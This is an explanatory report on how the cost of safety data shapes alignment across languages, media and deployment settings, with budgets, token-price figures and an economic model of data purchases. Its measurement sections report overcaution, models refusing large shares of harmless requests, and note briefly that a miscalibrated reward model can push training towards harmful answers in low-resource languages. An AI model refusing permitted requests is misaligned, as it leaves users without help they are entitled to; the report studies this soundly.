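# How the cost of safety data shapes which languages and modalities get aligned

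## What safety training is and why coverage can be uneven

Safety training is the stage of building an AI model when developers teach it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, even on delicate subjects. It uses safety data, which consists of sample requests with good answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, and test questions that probe for failures. Each item is in a particular language and medium. Yong, Ermis and colleagues note in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) that most safety data is in English or Chinese. But models also reply in Javanese and Tamil, describe photographs, hold spoken conversations and operate other software.

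A safety gap is a difference in safe behaviour between two languages, two media or two uses of the same model. Cost is an obvious possible cause. A developer that wants its model to behave as well in Javanese as in English may have to pay for much of the safety data again, in Javanese. The amount depends on what each training step requires.

### From web text to a model that refuses

Suppose a man asks how to get into his ex-wife's email account without her noticing, and a woman asks how she can tell whether her ex-husband is reading her email. The first request is harmful, while the second is harmless but sensitive, because it shares most of its vocabulary with the first and a useful answer has to mention how intruders get into accounts.

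A model first learns from general text in a stage called pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes this stage as exposure to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. The web contains advice on both breaking into accounts and securing them, and a base model may continue a question about either with the kind of text that usually follows it. Developers filter out some harmful content beforehand. Language already matters at this stage because the model learns most about the languages with the most pages. In a language with few pages, it may have trouble with ordinary sentences, and even more trouble with the euphemisms people use for a crime.

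The developer next trains the model on supervised examples, each of which pairs a request with the answer the developer wants. The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method the company used for GPT-5. Every request belongs to a category, such as privacy, that has a written policy. The developers attach the policy to the request and have a model write out its reasoning and an answer. A second model judges the answers and removes the unsafe ones. The developers then remove the policy from the requests and train the new model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

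The examples teach the model three kinds of response. The woman gets a direct answer, which tells her to check the log of recent sign-ins, look for forwarding rules and change the password. The man gets a refusal with a short reason and an alternative, perhaps a lawyer's help if the account holds documents he has a right to. The third kind, a "safe completion", gives general information but leaves out the operational detail. It suits dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, such as a student's question about how attackers defeat two-step sign-in. The policy could stay in English for every market, but the requests and answers have to be written in a particular language, and an example that teaches the model about pictures has to include a picture.

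Supervised examples show the model one good answer at a time, and preference judgments add comparisons between answers. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a reward model learns from many such choices to score answers. Usually, if the two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), so an answer that scores two points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. Training the reward model adjusts its scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

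Yuan and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it keeps to the policy (*s*) and how much it helps (*h*). The reward is the product, *r* = *h* × *s*. Some invented numbers show how this works. Full instructions for the man might have *h* = 0.9 but *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal, safe but nearly useless, might get 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while one that offers a real alternative might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. For the woman, a full answer gets 0.9 and a refusal perhaps 0.1, so the same formula discourages needless refusals.

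Now suppose the man writes in Javanese, and the scoring model, which was trained on little Javanese, gives the instructions a safety score of 0.7 instead of 0. Their reward becomes 0.63, which is higher than the reward for the best refusal, so training would push the model towards the harmful answer. Training with a reward model that is unreliable in a language can therefore make the trained model less safe in that language.

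Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but they still need pairs of chosen and rejected answers. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) report that most safety methods were built for English and depend on large annotated datasets that most languages lack.

Reading and comparing answers is slow, so developers also let models do some of the judging. In constitutional AI, the best-known version, people write a list of principles. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the principles and rewrites it, and the draft and the rewrite make a preference pair. A draft that tells the man how to get in would be rewritten as a refusal. AI feedback needs far fewer human judgments, but it still has to be adapted to each language. Yong and colleagues say this would take principles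 that reflect the harms of the culture concerned, a model capable enough in the language to apply them, and native speakers to check the result.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes another obstacle. Safety data has to contain harmful requests, and a well-trained model will often refuse when a developer asks it to translate or paraphrase one.

All of these steps change the model itself, but a finished product has other parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. One common part is a guard model, a separate model that screens requests before the main model receives them or answers before the user sees them. A guard model could block the man's question, or block the answer if the main model wrongly gives one.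 It could also block the woman's question by mistake if it has learned to react to her words rather than her intent.

Guard models learn from labelled examples too. Lemofouet and colleagues report that the makers of CultureGuard, one such model, used 386,000 samples in nine languages. A guard model that takes only text cannot check images, so *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), a paper on a guard model for text and images, leaves text-only models out of its image comparisons.

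The last step is testing. Developers run fixed sets of test requests and employ red-teamers, who look for ways to make the model misbehave. The failures they find can become new training examples. If a tester discovers that the model helps the man when he claims to be worried about his ex-wife's safety, the developer can add that case and train again. But testers can only judge answers in a language they can read. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes joint tests in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, run by a group of government AI safety institutes that could call on native speakers of those languages.

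Developers publish little about how far their safety work extends. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models with published reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, and five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in more than one language. Developers may do work they don't publish, so the actual number may be higher than five.

### Two kinds of error

A model fails these tests if it helps the man or turns the woman away. The unsafe response rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when it should refuse or redirect. Testers report over-refusal as the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The invented figures below give both rates for one model in four languages, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each.

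| Language | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 5 |
| Language A | 1 | 17 |
| Language B | 17 | 1 |
| Language C | 17 | 17 |

The model gives the fewest unsafe responses in Language A, but it also refuses harmless questions in that language more than three times as often as in English. In Language B, it rarely refuses any request, even those it should refuse. Counting only unsafe responses or only refusals would therefore make one of these languages look better served than it is.

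In Language C, the model lacks the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it probably needs better data or a better command of the language to do so. Changing its general level of caution wouldn't help, because more caution would lead it to answer fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. In A and B, the model may tell the two apart about as well as it does in English but refuse too often or too rarely, in which case changing its level of caution would fix most of the problem.

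Over-refusal is the harder of the two to measure, because someone must decide what counts as harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues create harmless requests by replacing the harmful words in harmful requests with innocent ones, which keeps the phrasing nearly the same. When fluent speakers of 11 languages checked a sample, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the refusals that such a test counts as errors may be reasonable.

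Neither rate measures how useful a model's answers are. A model that replies to everything in gibberish gives no harmful help and refuses nobody, so it could score zero on both. More realistically, a model may answer the woman but leave out the useful half of the answer. To catch this, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared each model's answers to harmless requests with those of a copy with its refusal mechanism disabled, and had another model pick the more helpful answer in each pair.

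### Languages, modalities and deployment contexts

A low-resource language has little digital text, however many people speak it. Researchers usually measure the amount of text by the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) follows a common convention that classes a language as high-resource if it accounts for more than 1% of pages, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%.

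They class Javanese as low-resource, although it is one of the larger languages in the world. Estimates range from 68 million native speakers to the "more than 80 million" that Wikitongues gives in *Ayu speaking Javanese (Multiple Variaties)* (2017). Most Javanese speakers also know Indonesian, and they presumably use it online for much of what they might otherwise have written in Javanese. In one web collection that *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022) lists, the Indonesian portion is more than 900 times the size of the Javanese portion.

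Javanese is not the only language with little web text relative to its number of speakers. *The Obscure Limitation of Modular Multilingual Language Models* (2023) lists Bengali with 300 million speakers and 0.093% of Common Crawl, and Finnish with 5.4 million speakers and 0.398%. Finnish's share per speaker is roughly 240 times Bengali's. Armenian has as many speakers as Finnish but about a twelfth of its share. English makes up 46% of the archive. The 12 South Asian languages in *IndicSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests, have over 1.2 billion native speakers in total but are still considered comparatively low-resource beside English. The more than 2,000 African languages together make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a web collection that excludes English, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) by Azime, Alabi and colleagues.

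A language's share of web text is only a rough guide to its share of a given model's training data. Yoo and colleagues point out that Qwen3, built by a Chinese company, probably had more Chinese in its training text than Common Crawl would suggest. Developers rarely publish the real proportions, so researchers have to rely on web share.

A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, images, speech, other audio or video. A person could type a request or say it to a voice assistant in the same words. But a model that takes in sound directly has to recognise the spoken request despite accents and background noise, which text training examples don't contain.

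A deployment context is the setting in which people use a model. In a chat app, the developer controls everything around the model, including the guard models. Another company may use the same model through an application programming interface, which lets software call the model directly, to build a customer-service bot with different instructions and perhaps different filters. In an agent, a setup that lets the model use tools such as a web browser, the harm can also take a different form. A chatbot could tell the man how to get into the account, while an agent could try to get in for him, and an example that teaches a model to withhold instructions may not teach it to refuse to act.

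### Whether cost is the cause

Safety training would quickly become expensive if every step needed new data for every language, modality and deployment context. That much data may not be necessary, because safety training in one language sometimes carries over to another, which researchers call transfer. The question is whether weak coverage, where it exists, results from the cost of safety data, and if so, whether cheaper data or better incentives would fix it.

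The remedy depends on why coverage is uneven. If cost is the only thing stopping developers from protecting Javanese speakers, cheaper data should close much of the gap. If developers have little to gain from protecting them, they might not use even a free dataset, and legal duties or large customers' purchasing rules would matter more. If a model's Javanese is too poor for it to recognise a harmful request, extra safety examples may achieve little until the model has learned more of the language. These explanations are hard to separate because a shortage of Javanese text can both raise the cost of safety data and weaken the model's Javanese.

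## What safety data costs in different languages and modalities

Developers rarely publish what they spend on safety data. Most public prices come from academic groups, which often state in an appendix what they paid translators and labellers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a smaller commercial contract for preference data at about $500,000 over six weeks. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data-labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of running the computers that trained that year's leading models. The ratio is rough, since the revenue includes other customers' orders and the computing cost covers only final training runs. Still, human work is probably a large expense even before a developer adds languages.

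A developer pays a fixed cost once for each language or modality, however many examples it makes, and a marginal cost for each additional example.

| Part of the bill | Type | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a harm policy for a place | Fixed | More countries and cultures |
| Recruiting and training native speakers | Mostly fixed | More languages, staff turnover |
| Writing or translating prompts and answers | Marginal | More examples |
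| Labelling and checking | Marginal | More examples, more people per example |
| Computing | Marginal | Longer inputs, more tokens per word |
| Testing again | Recurring | More releases |

### Policies and people

A harm policy written for one country will miss some of what is dangerous in another. To build *AfriGuard*, a safety dataset in 10 African languages, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) started from an English benchmark and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. They consulted two experts on AI governance in Africa, settled on 10 categories of harm, and collected about 500 local scenarios for each language. In one scenario, fraudsters in Goma pose as aid agencies and collect money for refugees. The paper gives no budget, and no one seems to have published what it costs to adapt a harm policy to a country.

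The project employed 45 people for 10 languages: 30 labellers, 10 coordinators, three people who oversaw the labelling and two administrators. Each language needed its own coordinator to recruit, train and supervise three labellers. Other projects also spent money on selection. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asia, hired 50 native speakers across seven languages and paid every candidate for a trial round, including those who failed it.

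Even developers with money can't always find labellers quickly. Lambert says data vendors are short of organised workers and tend to favour large orders and well-known customers, so a small order in a small language is unlikely to come first. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper that draws on 207 studies, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) note that safety work outside English often comes later and relies on smaller pools of raters.

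### Writing, translating and labelling

Human translation can be inexpensive. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test in seven African languages, paid native speakers $0.50 per prompt to correct machine translations and adapt them to local culture. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech dataset in Nigerian languages, paid the same amount per translated sentence, or more than $11,000 in total. At that rate, 5,000 one-sentence prompts would cost $2,500 per language. Machine translation alone costs far less, but Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper on low-resource languages, warns that machine-translated text may lack precision and cultural context.

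Preference judgments cost a similar amount. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on reward models, estimates a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 for each pair of answers, which took a person 10 seconds to five minutes to judge. SEA-SafeguardBench paid $18 an hour, and *PolyGuard* (2025), a paper on a guard model for 17 languages, paid $12 an hour.

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but these rates give little sign that a single item costs more in Yoruba than in English. Lower wages may offset the shortage of qualified people. The extra expense of a new language seems to come mainly from fixed costs and from paying for the same work again.

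Several people usually judge each item. AfriGuard's method requires three people to rate each scenario, three to label each prompt safe or unsafe, and three to assign each prompt a category. A language with 500 scenarios and 2,000 prompts therefore needs about 13,500 judgments, and reviewers also have to check the translated prompts and answers. At $0.10 each, the judgments would cost $1,350, which is probably less than it costs to find and train the people who make them.

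Rejected drafts raise the cost of each usable example. The model Grok 3 generated the AfriGuard scenarios in English, and local reviewers rated at least 98% of them plausible in every language group except Wolof, where the figure was 85%. A developer that discarded the implausible ones would need about 18% more Wolof drafts than if all were usable. Since the drafts were in English, the lower rate probably came from the model's inaccuracy about life in Senegal rather than from poor Wolof.

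Published prices probably understate what safety data costs, because many are for harmless text. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), one of the largest recent public sets of human preference judgments, removed unsafe prompts and answers before people saw the data. Specialists also cost more than general labellers. Zhu and Kang assume $100 for each human-made example of a hard reasoning problem, and a safety example that only a virologist can judge might cost a similar amount.

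AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the cost of a preference judgment at $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from an AI. *HRLAIF* (2024) put the cost of comparing nine answers to one prompt at about ¥150 with human labelers and ¥0.35 with AI. AI prices have since fallen. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens in 2023, and GPT-5 now costs about a 24th of that.

Developers have to buy some safety data more than once. According to Lambert, preference judgments work best when they compare answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so old judgments become less useful as models change. Prompts and harm policies stay useful longer. But even if a developer reuses every test prompt, each release produces new answers that a person or an automated grader must judge. Developers don't appear to publish what a round of multilingual safety testing costs.

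### Why the same sentence costs more in some scripts

Models process text in tokens, which are pieces of words, and most companies charge by the token. The tokenizer, the program that splits the text, usually builds its vocabulary by starting with single bytes, merging the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text into a new token, and repeating this many thousands of times. If the sample is mostly English, common English words end up as single tokens, while a word in a rare script may stay split into single characters or even parts of characters.

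The token premium measures the effect:

*P* = tokens needed in the language ÷ tokens needed for the same text in English

A premium of 3 means the same content takes up three times as much of the model's limited input space and, at equal prices per token, costs three times as much. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's service in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more for poorer results. Lucas and colleagues cite that study as showing a difference of up to 5.6 times.

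Newer tokenizers have reduced the premium for many languages but not all. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences. The table gives premiums for OpenAI's older and newer tokenizers and for one from Sarvam AI, which builds models for Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
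| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

The Sarvam column suggests that scripts account for little of the premium. Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also have high premiums. On the newer OpenAI tokenizer, Câmara's *Inherited Weights* (2026) measured premiums of 6.8 for Amharic and 3.1 for Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with many accents. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Yoruba had the highest premium of the languages it tested on that tokenizer, and suggests that the reasons include accents and the make-up of the tokenizer's training text. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) found that premiums differed even between tokenizers that were each trained on a single language, so an unequal mix of languages isn't the whole explanation.

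*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compared tokenizers from current models on 124 translations of the same news text. The median token premium was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. For Khmer it ranged from 2.4 to 14.3, so the choice of model can affect the premium more than the choice of language.

The premium adds little to the cost of making safety data. At the GPT-5 prices that Arimbur and colleagues list ($1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens), a model can read 500 tokens of instructions and write a 500-token example for about half a cent. The same example would cost about 3 cents in Odia and 8 cents in Santali, still well below the 50 cents a person might be paid to translate a prompt.

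The price gap between languages matters more when a model runs all day. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service bot with 100,000 chats a month would cost about $600 in English and $3,000 in Odia on GPT-4o. The same multiplier would apply to a guard model that reads every message. Tests of agents can also become expensive, because an agent often resends the whole history of a session at each step. In Serval's simulation of a long session, French text reached a higher price band at step 29 and English text at step 41.

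### Pictures, speech and video

Adding a picture can change whether a piece of text is safe. "Where does she live?" is harmless with a drawing of a cartoon character but could be dangerous with a photograph of a stranger. Labellers therefore have to judge each picture and question together, rather than label them separately and combine the labels.

Annotating images and video takes time. *MRMR* (2025), a test that uses questions with images, reports 10 minutes to annotate a question and four to validate it. At its base rate of $7 an hour, that comes to about $1.63 per question. *MMVU* (2025), which uses video, reports 20 minutes to annotate a question and four to validate it, at a cost of about $4.85 including bonuses. In *AVSCap* (2026), a description of one clip cost about $4. These figures are for academic questions and ordinary scenes, and work on harmful material may be slower.

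More detailed labels cost more. *HAPACT* (2026), a dataset of violence, falls and explosions in films, paid $0.12 to mark when an impact happened and $1.50 to mark where on the body it happened.

Speech is cheap to record, but safety data needs many voices. NaijaS2ST recruited more than 250 people and paid each speaker $15 for about 250 sentences, or 6 cents per sentence. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) includes requests that are harmless as text but risky because of who is speaking or where. For instance, a question about how to travel alone calls for a different answer if the speaker sounds like a small child. The benchmark's voices vary in age, accent, sex and emotion. If each request needs six voices, recording it costs 36 cents at the NaijaS2ST rate, not including checking.

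Using AI instead of human labelers saves less on video than on text because the model has to process much more input for each video. For *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) paid crowdworkers $6,000 to label about 20,000 YouTube videos, with three people per video. They also ran GPT-4-Turbo three times on each video, using 15 images and up to 3,000 words of transcript, for about $3,500. The model was about 40% cheaper, whereas in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* an AI text label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. Newer models would probably widen the gap between AI and human labeling costs.

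A developer can also generate the media. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) reports prices of about $0.10 for an image and $0.85 for a five-second video, including its opening image.

The law limits what developers can collect, whatever their budget. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so a developer can't simply gather examples to teach a model to recognise them. Copyright is a lesser obstacle because a dataset can release links and time stamps instead of the videos, as AVSCap does. But links stop working, and Jo and Wojcieszak point out that their dataset lacks videos that YouTube had already removed, which may have been the most clearly harmful.

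### Labellers' working conditions

Safety data requires people to read, watch or listen to distressing material. HAPACT warned applicants that its clips could cause discomfort or fatigue. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a guard-model project in Southeast Asia, paid its 32 reviewers $18 an hour and let them opt out. Speech can require more of people than text, because someone has to say the words. *RedVox* (2026), a safety test for speech models, took its prompts from existing datasets partly to spare participants from inventing them.

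Annotators' working conditions can differ within one project. Jo and Wojcieszak had ten students label videos over four months, and regularly checked on their emotional state, workload and breaks. Their crowdworkers first took a qualifying test of five videos, and received nothing if they got more than one wrong. Those who passed were paid $2 to label 25 more. The consent form estimated that the job would take 5 to 20 minutes, and a worker who took 20 minutes earned $6 an hour.

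Protecting labellers better costs money, because breaks reduce output and a project that lets labellers opt out needs spare ones. A small language may have few spare labellers, so the same people could see more of the worst material. These accounts all come from academic projects, most of which describe their precautions because ethics boards or publishers ask for them. They don't show how commercial vendors treat their workers.

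### The alignment tax

Safety training can also make a model less useful, a loss often called the alignment tax. The model may do worse at ordinary tasks or refuse harmless requests. To detect a drop in performance on ordinary tasks, a developer has to run the same tests in each language before and after safety training, which adds to the direct cost.

Neuwinger and colleagues measured the second kind of loss in open models. GPT-OSS-20B answered no more than 0.5% of the harmful requests in their two main test sets, but it refused 32% of the harmless ones in one set and 45% in the other. Qwen3.5-27B was about as safe but refused 3.5% and 17% of the harmless requests, so a model can be very safe without refusing nearly as many of them.

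Two versions of Apertus, an open multilingual model, show how many more harmless requests a model could refuse when it answers fewer harmful ones. On one set, the newer 8-billion-parameter version answered 1.9% of translated harmful requests, down from 10.1%, and refused 25.1% of harmless ones, up from 10.2%. At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 dangerous-sounding requests were harmful, the newer version would give about 8 fewer harmful answers and refuse about 134 more harmless requests per 1,000. The versions may differ in more than their safety training, and some of the extra refusals may be reasonable, because reviewers disputed many of the "harmless" labels.

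Developers can reduce over-refusal by training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but that data costs money too. AfriGuard has two safe prompts and two unsafe ones for each scenario, so about half of its prompts are for training or testing a model to help when it should.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer wants 5,000 checked examples in English text, then 5,000 in each of 50 languages including English, and finally 5,000 in each of text, speech, images and video for every language. The developer pays $18 an hour everywhere. Writing an example takes 6 minutes for text, 8 for speech, 10 for an image and 20 for video, and checking it takes another 4. The image and video writing times follow MRMR and MMVU, and the other times are guesses. An example then costs $3.00 in text, $3.60 in speech, $4.20 with an image and $7.20 with video.

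The fixed costs are also guesses. Each language needs 400 hours of work by a coordinator and local experts at $50 an hour, or $20,000, and each extra modality adds $5,000 per language for new instructions, equipment and trials.

In the cheaper version, AI writes the examples and people check a tenth of them. The AI costs per example are 2 cents for text, 5 cents for speech (another guess), 10 cents for images and 85 cents for video.

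| Coverage | Examples | People write and check everything | AI writes, people check a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 5,000 | $35,000 | $20,700 |
| Text in 50 languages | 250,000 | $1.75 million | $1.04 million |
| Four modalities in 50 languages | 1,000,000 | $6.25 million | $2.13 million |

Full coverage costs about 180 times as much as English text when people do all the work. Using AI cuts the total by two-thirds but barely reduces the fixed costs, so their share rises from 28% to 82%. The guess about fixed costs therefore affects the total much more when AI is used. If fixed costs were half as high, the total would fall by 41% with AI, compared with 14% when people do all the work.

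Checking only a tenth of the examples is risky in languages that AI writes badly. If 15% of 5,000 examples are faulty, checking 500 would find about 75 of the 750 faulty ones. The developer would learn that it had a problem but would still have about 675 faulty examples. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for XSafety, a safety dataset in 10 languages. Professionals proofread the machine translations twice, then the makers inspected a random tenth, of which more than 99% passed. Checking all million AI-written examples once would raise the cost from $2.13 million to about $3.2 million, still about half the cost of having people write them.

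New releases add to these totals. If the developer tests each release with 500 requests per language and modality, it gets 100,000 answers to review. At two minutes per review, having one person review each answer would cost $60,000 per release, and having three people review each would cost $180,000.

If AI writes the examples and a tenth of them are checked, covering four modalities costs about $42,500 per language, of which $35,000 is spent before the first example is produced. On these assumptions, the developer pays the same for Wolof, which has about 5 million speakers, as for Hausa, which has 77 million.

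## How much safety data a developer will pay for

If covering Wolof costs a developer as much as covering Hausa, the decision to cover either depends on what the developer gets back. Safety data pays for itself only indirectly, by preventing accidents that would drive away customers, damage the company's reputation or lead to fines. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much data a company would buy if it cared only about profit.

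The paper describes one provider that rents out a language model and several competing companies that build products on it. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. This would damage the agency's reputation but not directly the provider's. The provider first decides how much safety data to buy, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add its own data before the agencies compete for customers. Tsoy considers only ordinary failures that more data would make rarer, such as toxic replies, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

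### What one more example is worth

Suppose an agency's chatbot has learned from *n* safety examples. Tsoy assumes that, for each unit the agency sells, accidents cost it

b / n^β

Here *b* is the cost with only one example, and *β* (beta) sets how quickly the cost falls as examples accumulate. At β = 0.5, the agency needs four times as much data to halve its accident costs, and 100 times as much to cut them by 90%. Tsoy uses a separate constant for the costs that data can't lower, which are ordinary production costs and the cost of accidents that would happen however much data the agency bought. This constant still affects how much data the agency buys, because an agency with higher costs sells less and so has less reason to buy data.

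Tsoy takes this curve from learning theory and from the scaling laws that researchers have measured in language models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) supports it more directly. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and developers use it to monitor for harmful content. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models, using between 32 and a million labels. Errors fell towards a floor as the number of labels increased, and they fell more steeply in larger models. Probes only detect harm, though, so the curve for a model's own answers could be different.

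The agency also needs to know how much a higher unit cost hurts it. Tsoy calls this *A*, the profit the agency loses when its cost per unit rises by one dollar:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

*M* is the number of consumers, *q* is the amount each one buys from a given agency, and *m* is the number of agencies. Gamma (*γ*) measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the agencies' products are. With γ = 0 the agencies don't compete, and the formula reduces to *Mq*, the number of units sold. With two agencies and γ = 0.5, *A* is about 7% higher, because an agency whose costs rise also loses some business to its rival. Doubling the number of consumers always doubles *A*.

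If each example costs *λ* (lambda), the agency wants to minimise its accident losses plus its spending on data:

total cost = bA / n^β + λn

One more example reduces the accident losses by about βbA / n^(β+1) and costs *λ*. The agency should keep buying as long as the reduction is larger than the cost, and stop when they are equal:

βbA / n^(β+1) = λ

Solving for *n* gives the best amount of data:

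n = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Multiplying both sides of the stopping condition by *n* shows that, at the optimum, spending on data, λn, equals *β* times the remaining accident losses. At β = 0.5, a company that buys the optimal amount of data spends $1 on it for every $2 of accident losses it still expects. A profit-maximising company therefore doesn't aim for zero accidents in any language, including English.

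### A language with a hundredth of the market

Tsoy's model does not include languages, so applying it to them extends the paper. One appendix makes this easier by showing that if a product has several safety properties, each with its own data and accident costs, the company can work out the best spending on each property separately. Safe behaviour in Javanese can be one such property and safe behaviour in English another. The formula gives the best choice for whoever bears the accident costs, which in Tsoy's model is the agency, so it fits a developer that runs its own chat app and takes the blame for the answers.

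Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Let β = 0.5, and suppose an English example costs $3. Suppose also that bA is $6 billion for English, meaning that accidents would cost the developer that much over the useful life of the data if the model had only one safety example. No developer would release such a model, but the figure fixes the height of the curve. The best amount of English data is

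(0.5 × $6 billion / $3)^(2/3) = 1 billion^(2/3) = 1 million examples

The data costs $3 million, and accidents still cost $6 million.

Now take a language with a hundredth of the market, where each example costs three times as much. Its bA is $60 million and its λ is $9, so the developer buys about 22,300 examples, or 45 times fewer than in English. Each user faces about 6.7 times the remaining risk, because 6.7 is the square root of 45. (This counts only the risk that data can reduce. If English and the smaller language share a floor of unavoidable accidents, the ratio of total risk is lower.)

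Most of the difference comes from the size of the market. At equal prices per example, the smaller language would still get 21.5 times less data and have 4.6 times the risk. Tripling the price alone would cut the data by about half and raise the risk by 44%. Published pay rates give little sign that an item costs more in a small language, so making examples cheaper may help less than hoped. If the price fell from $9 to $3, a developer would buy about twice as much data in the smaller language, but its speakers would still be much less safe than English speakers.

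These ratios depend heavily on *β*, which nobody seems to have measured for safety training in different languages. The table varies only *β*, with the smaller market and the higher price held fixed.

| β | Times less data than English | Times the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 17 | 17 |

Extra data reduces risk only slightly when *β* is low, so even a 96-fold shortage only triples the risk, while at a high *β* a smaller shortage raises the risk more. Counting examples is therefore a poor way to judge how much less safe a language is. If the steeper slopes that Wu and Wei found in larger models also hold for safety training, larger models might have a smaller data gap between languages but a wider relative gap in risk, even as risk fell in every language.

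Evidence from medicine can test the idea that companies invest less for smaller markets. Good products also create large markets, so a correlation between investment and market size proves little. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the American population. As the baby boomers grew older, the market shrank for drugs taken mainly by young people and grew for those taken by middle-aged people, for reasons unrelated to the drugs themselves. A 1% increase in a drug category's potential market led to 4% to 6% more new drugs.

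That looks far steeper than Tsoy's formula, in which a 1% larger market brings 0.67% more data at β = 0.5, partly because the potential market counts only changes in population and income. Acemoglu and Linn estimate that when the potential market grows by 1%, actual sales rise by about 4%, so the number of new non-generic drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, used newer methods and found a much weaker response, with 0.23% more new drugs for each 1% increase in market size.

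Extrapolated to a market 100 times smaller, Dubois and colleagues' estimate would mean about three times fewer new products, while a proportional response would mean 100 times fewer. Tsoy's formula gives a factor of 21.5, which is between the two. The comparison is loose because a company sells each drug separately but sells one AI model in many languages. Still, it suggests that we can fairly safely assume the direction of the effect but not its size.

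### When the best amount is zero

The formula always recommends buying some data, because Tsoy assumes that its cost rises strictly in line with the number of examples. A real developer also pays a fixed cost, *F*, before it gets the first one. Since spending on data at the optimum is *β* times the remaining accident losses, the two together come to (1 + β)bA / n^β. Tsoy gives an untrained model a baseline worth one example, so a developer that buys nothing loses bA. It should cover the language only if

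bA − (1 + β)bA / n^β > F

With a fixed cost of $20,000, as in the 50-language budget, and examples at $9 each, the developer buys nothing if bA is below about $23,200. Just above that figure, it buys about 118 examples, because a smaller purchase would not justify the fixed cost. Acemoglu and Linn's model of drug research has a similar cut-off. If a drug's market is too small for the expected profits to cover the cost of capital, companies do no research on it.

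A threshold of $23,200 corresponds to a language with about 1/260,000 of the English market, so on these numbers a fixed cost alone would hardly ever exclude a language that people use. But the calculation assumes that the model starts with almost no safe behaviour in the language, which ignores transfer from English.

Tsoy includes transfer because the provider's general data is less useful to an agency than data about the agency's own task. If the provider has *n* examples and the agency adds *k*, the agency's chatbot behaves as if it had learned from

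k + n^ρ

examples. The exponent *ρ* (rho) lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means better transfer. (Tsoy writes *n* + 1 in place of *n* to allow for the baseline, which makes no difference with large numbers.) Now let *n* be the English examples and *k* the local ones. At ρ = 0.5, a million English examples are worth 1,000 local ones. A developer that wants the equivalent of 800 local examples already has more than it wants and buys none.

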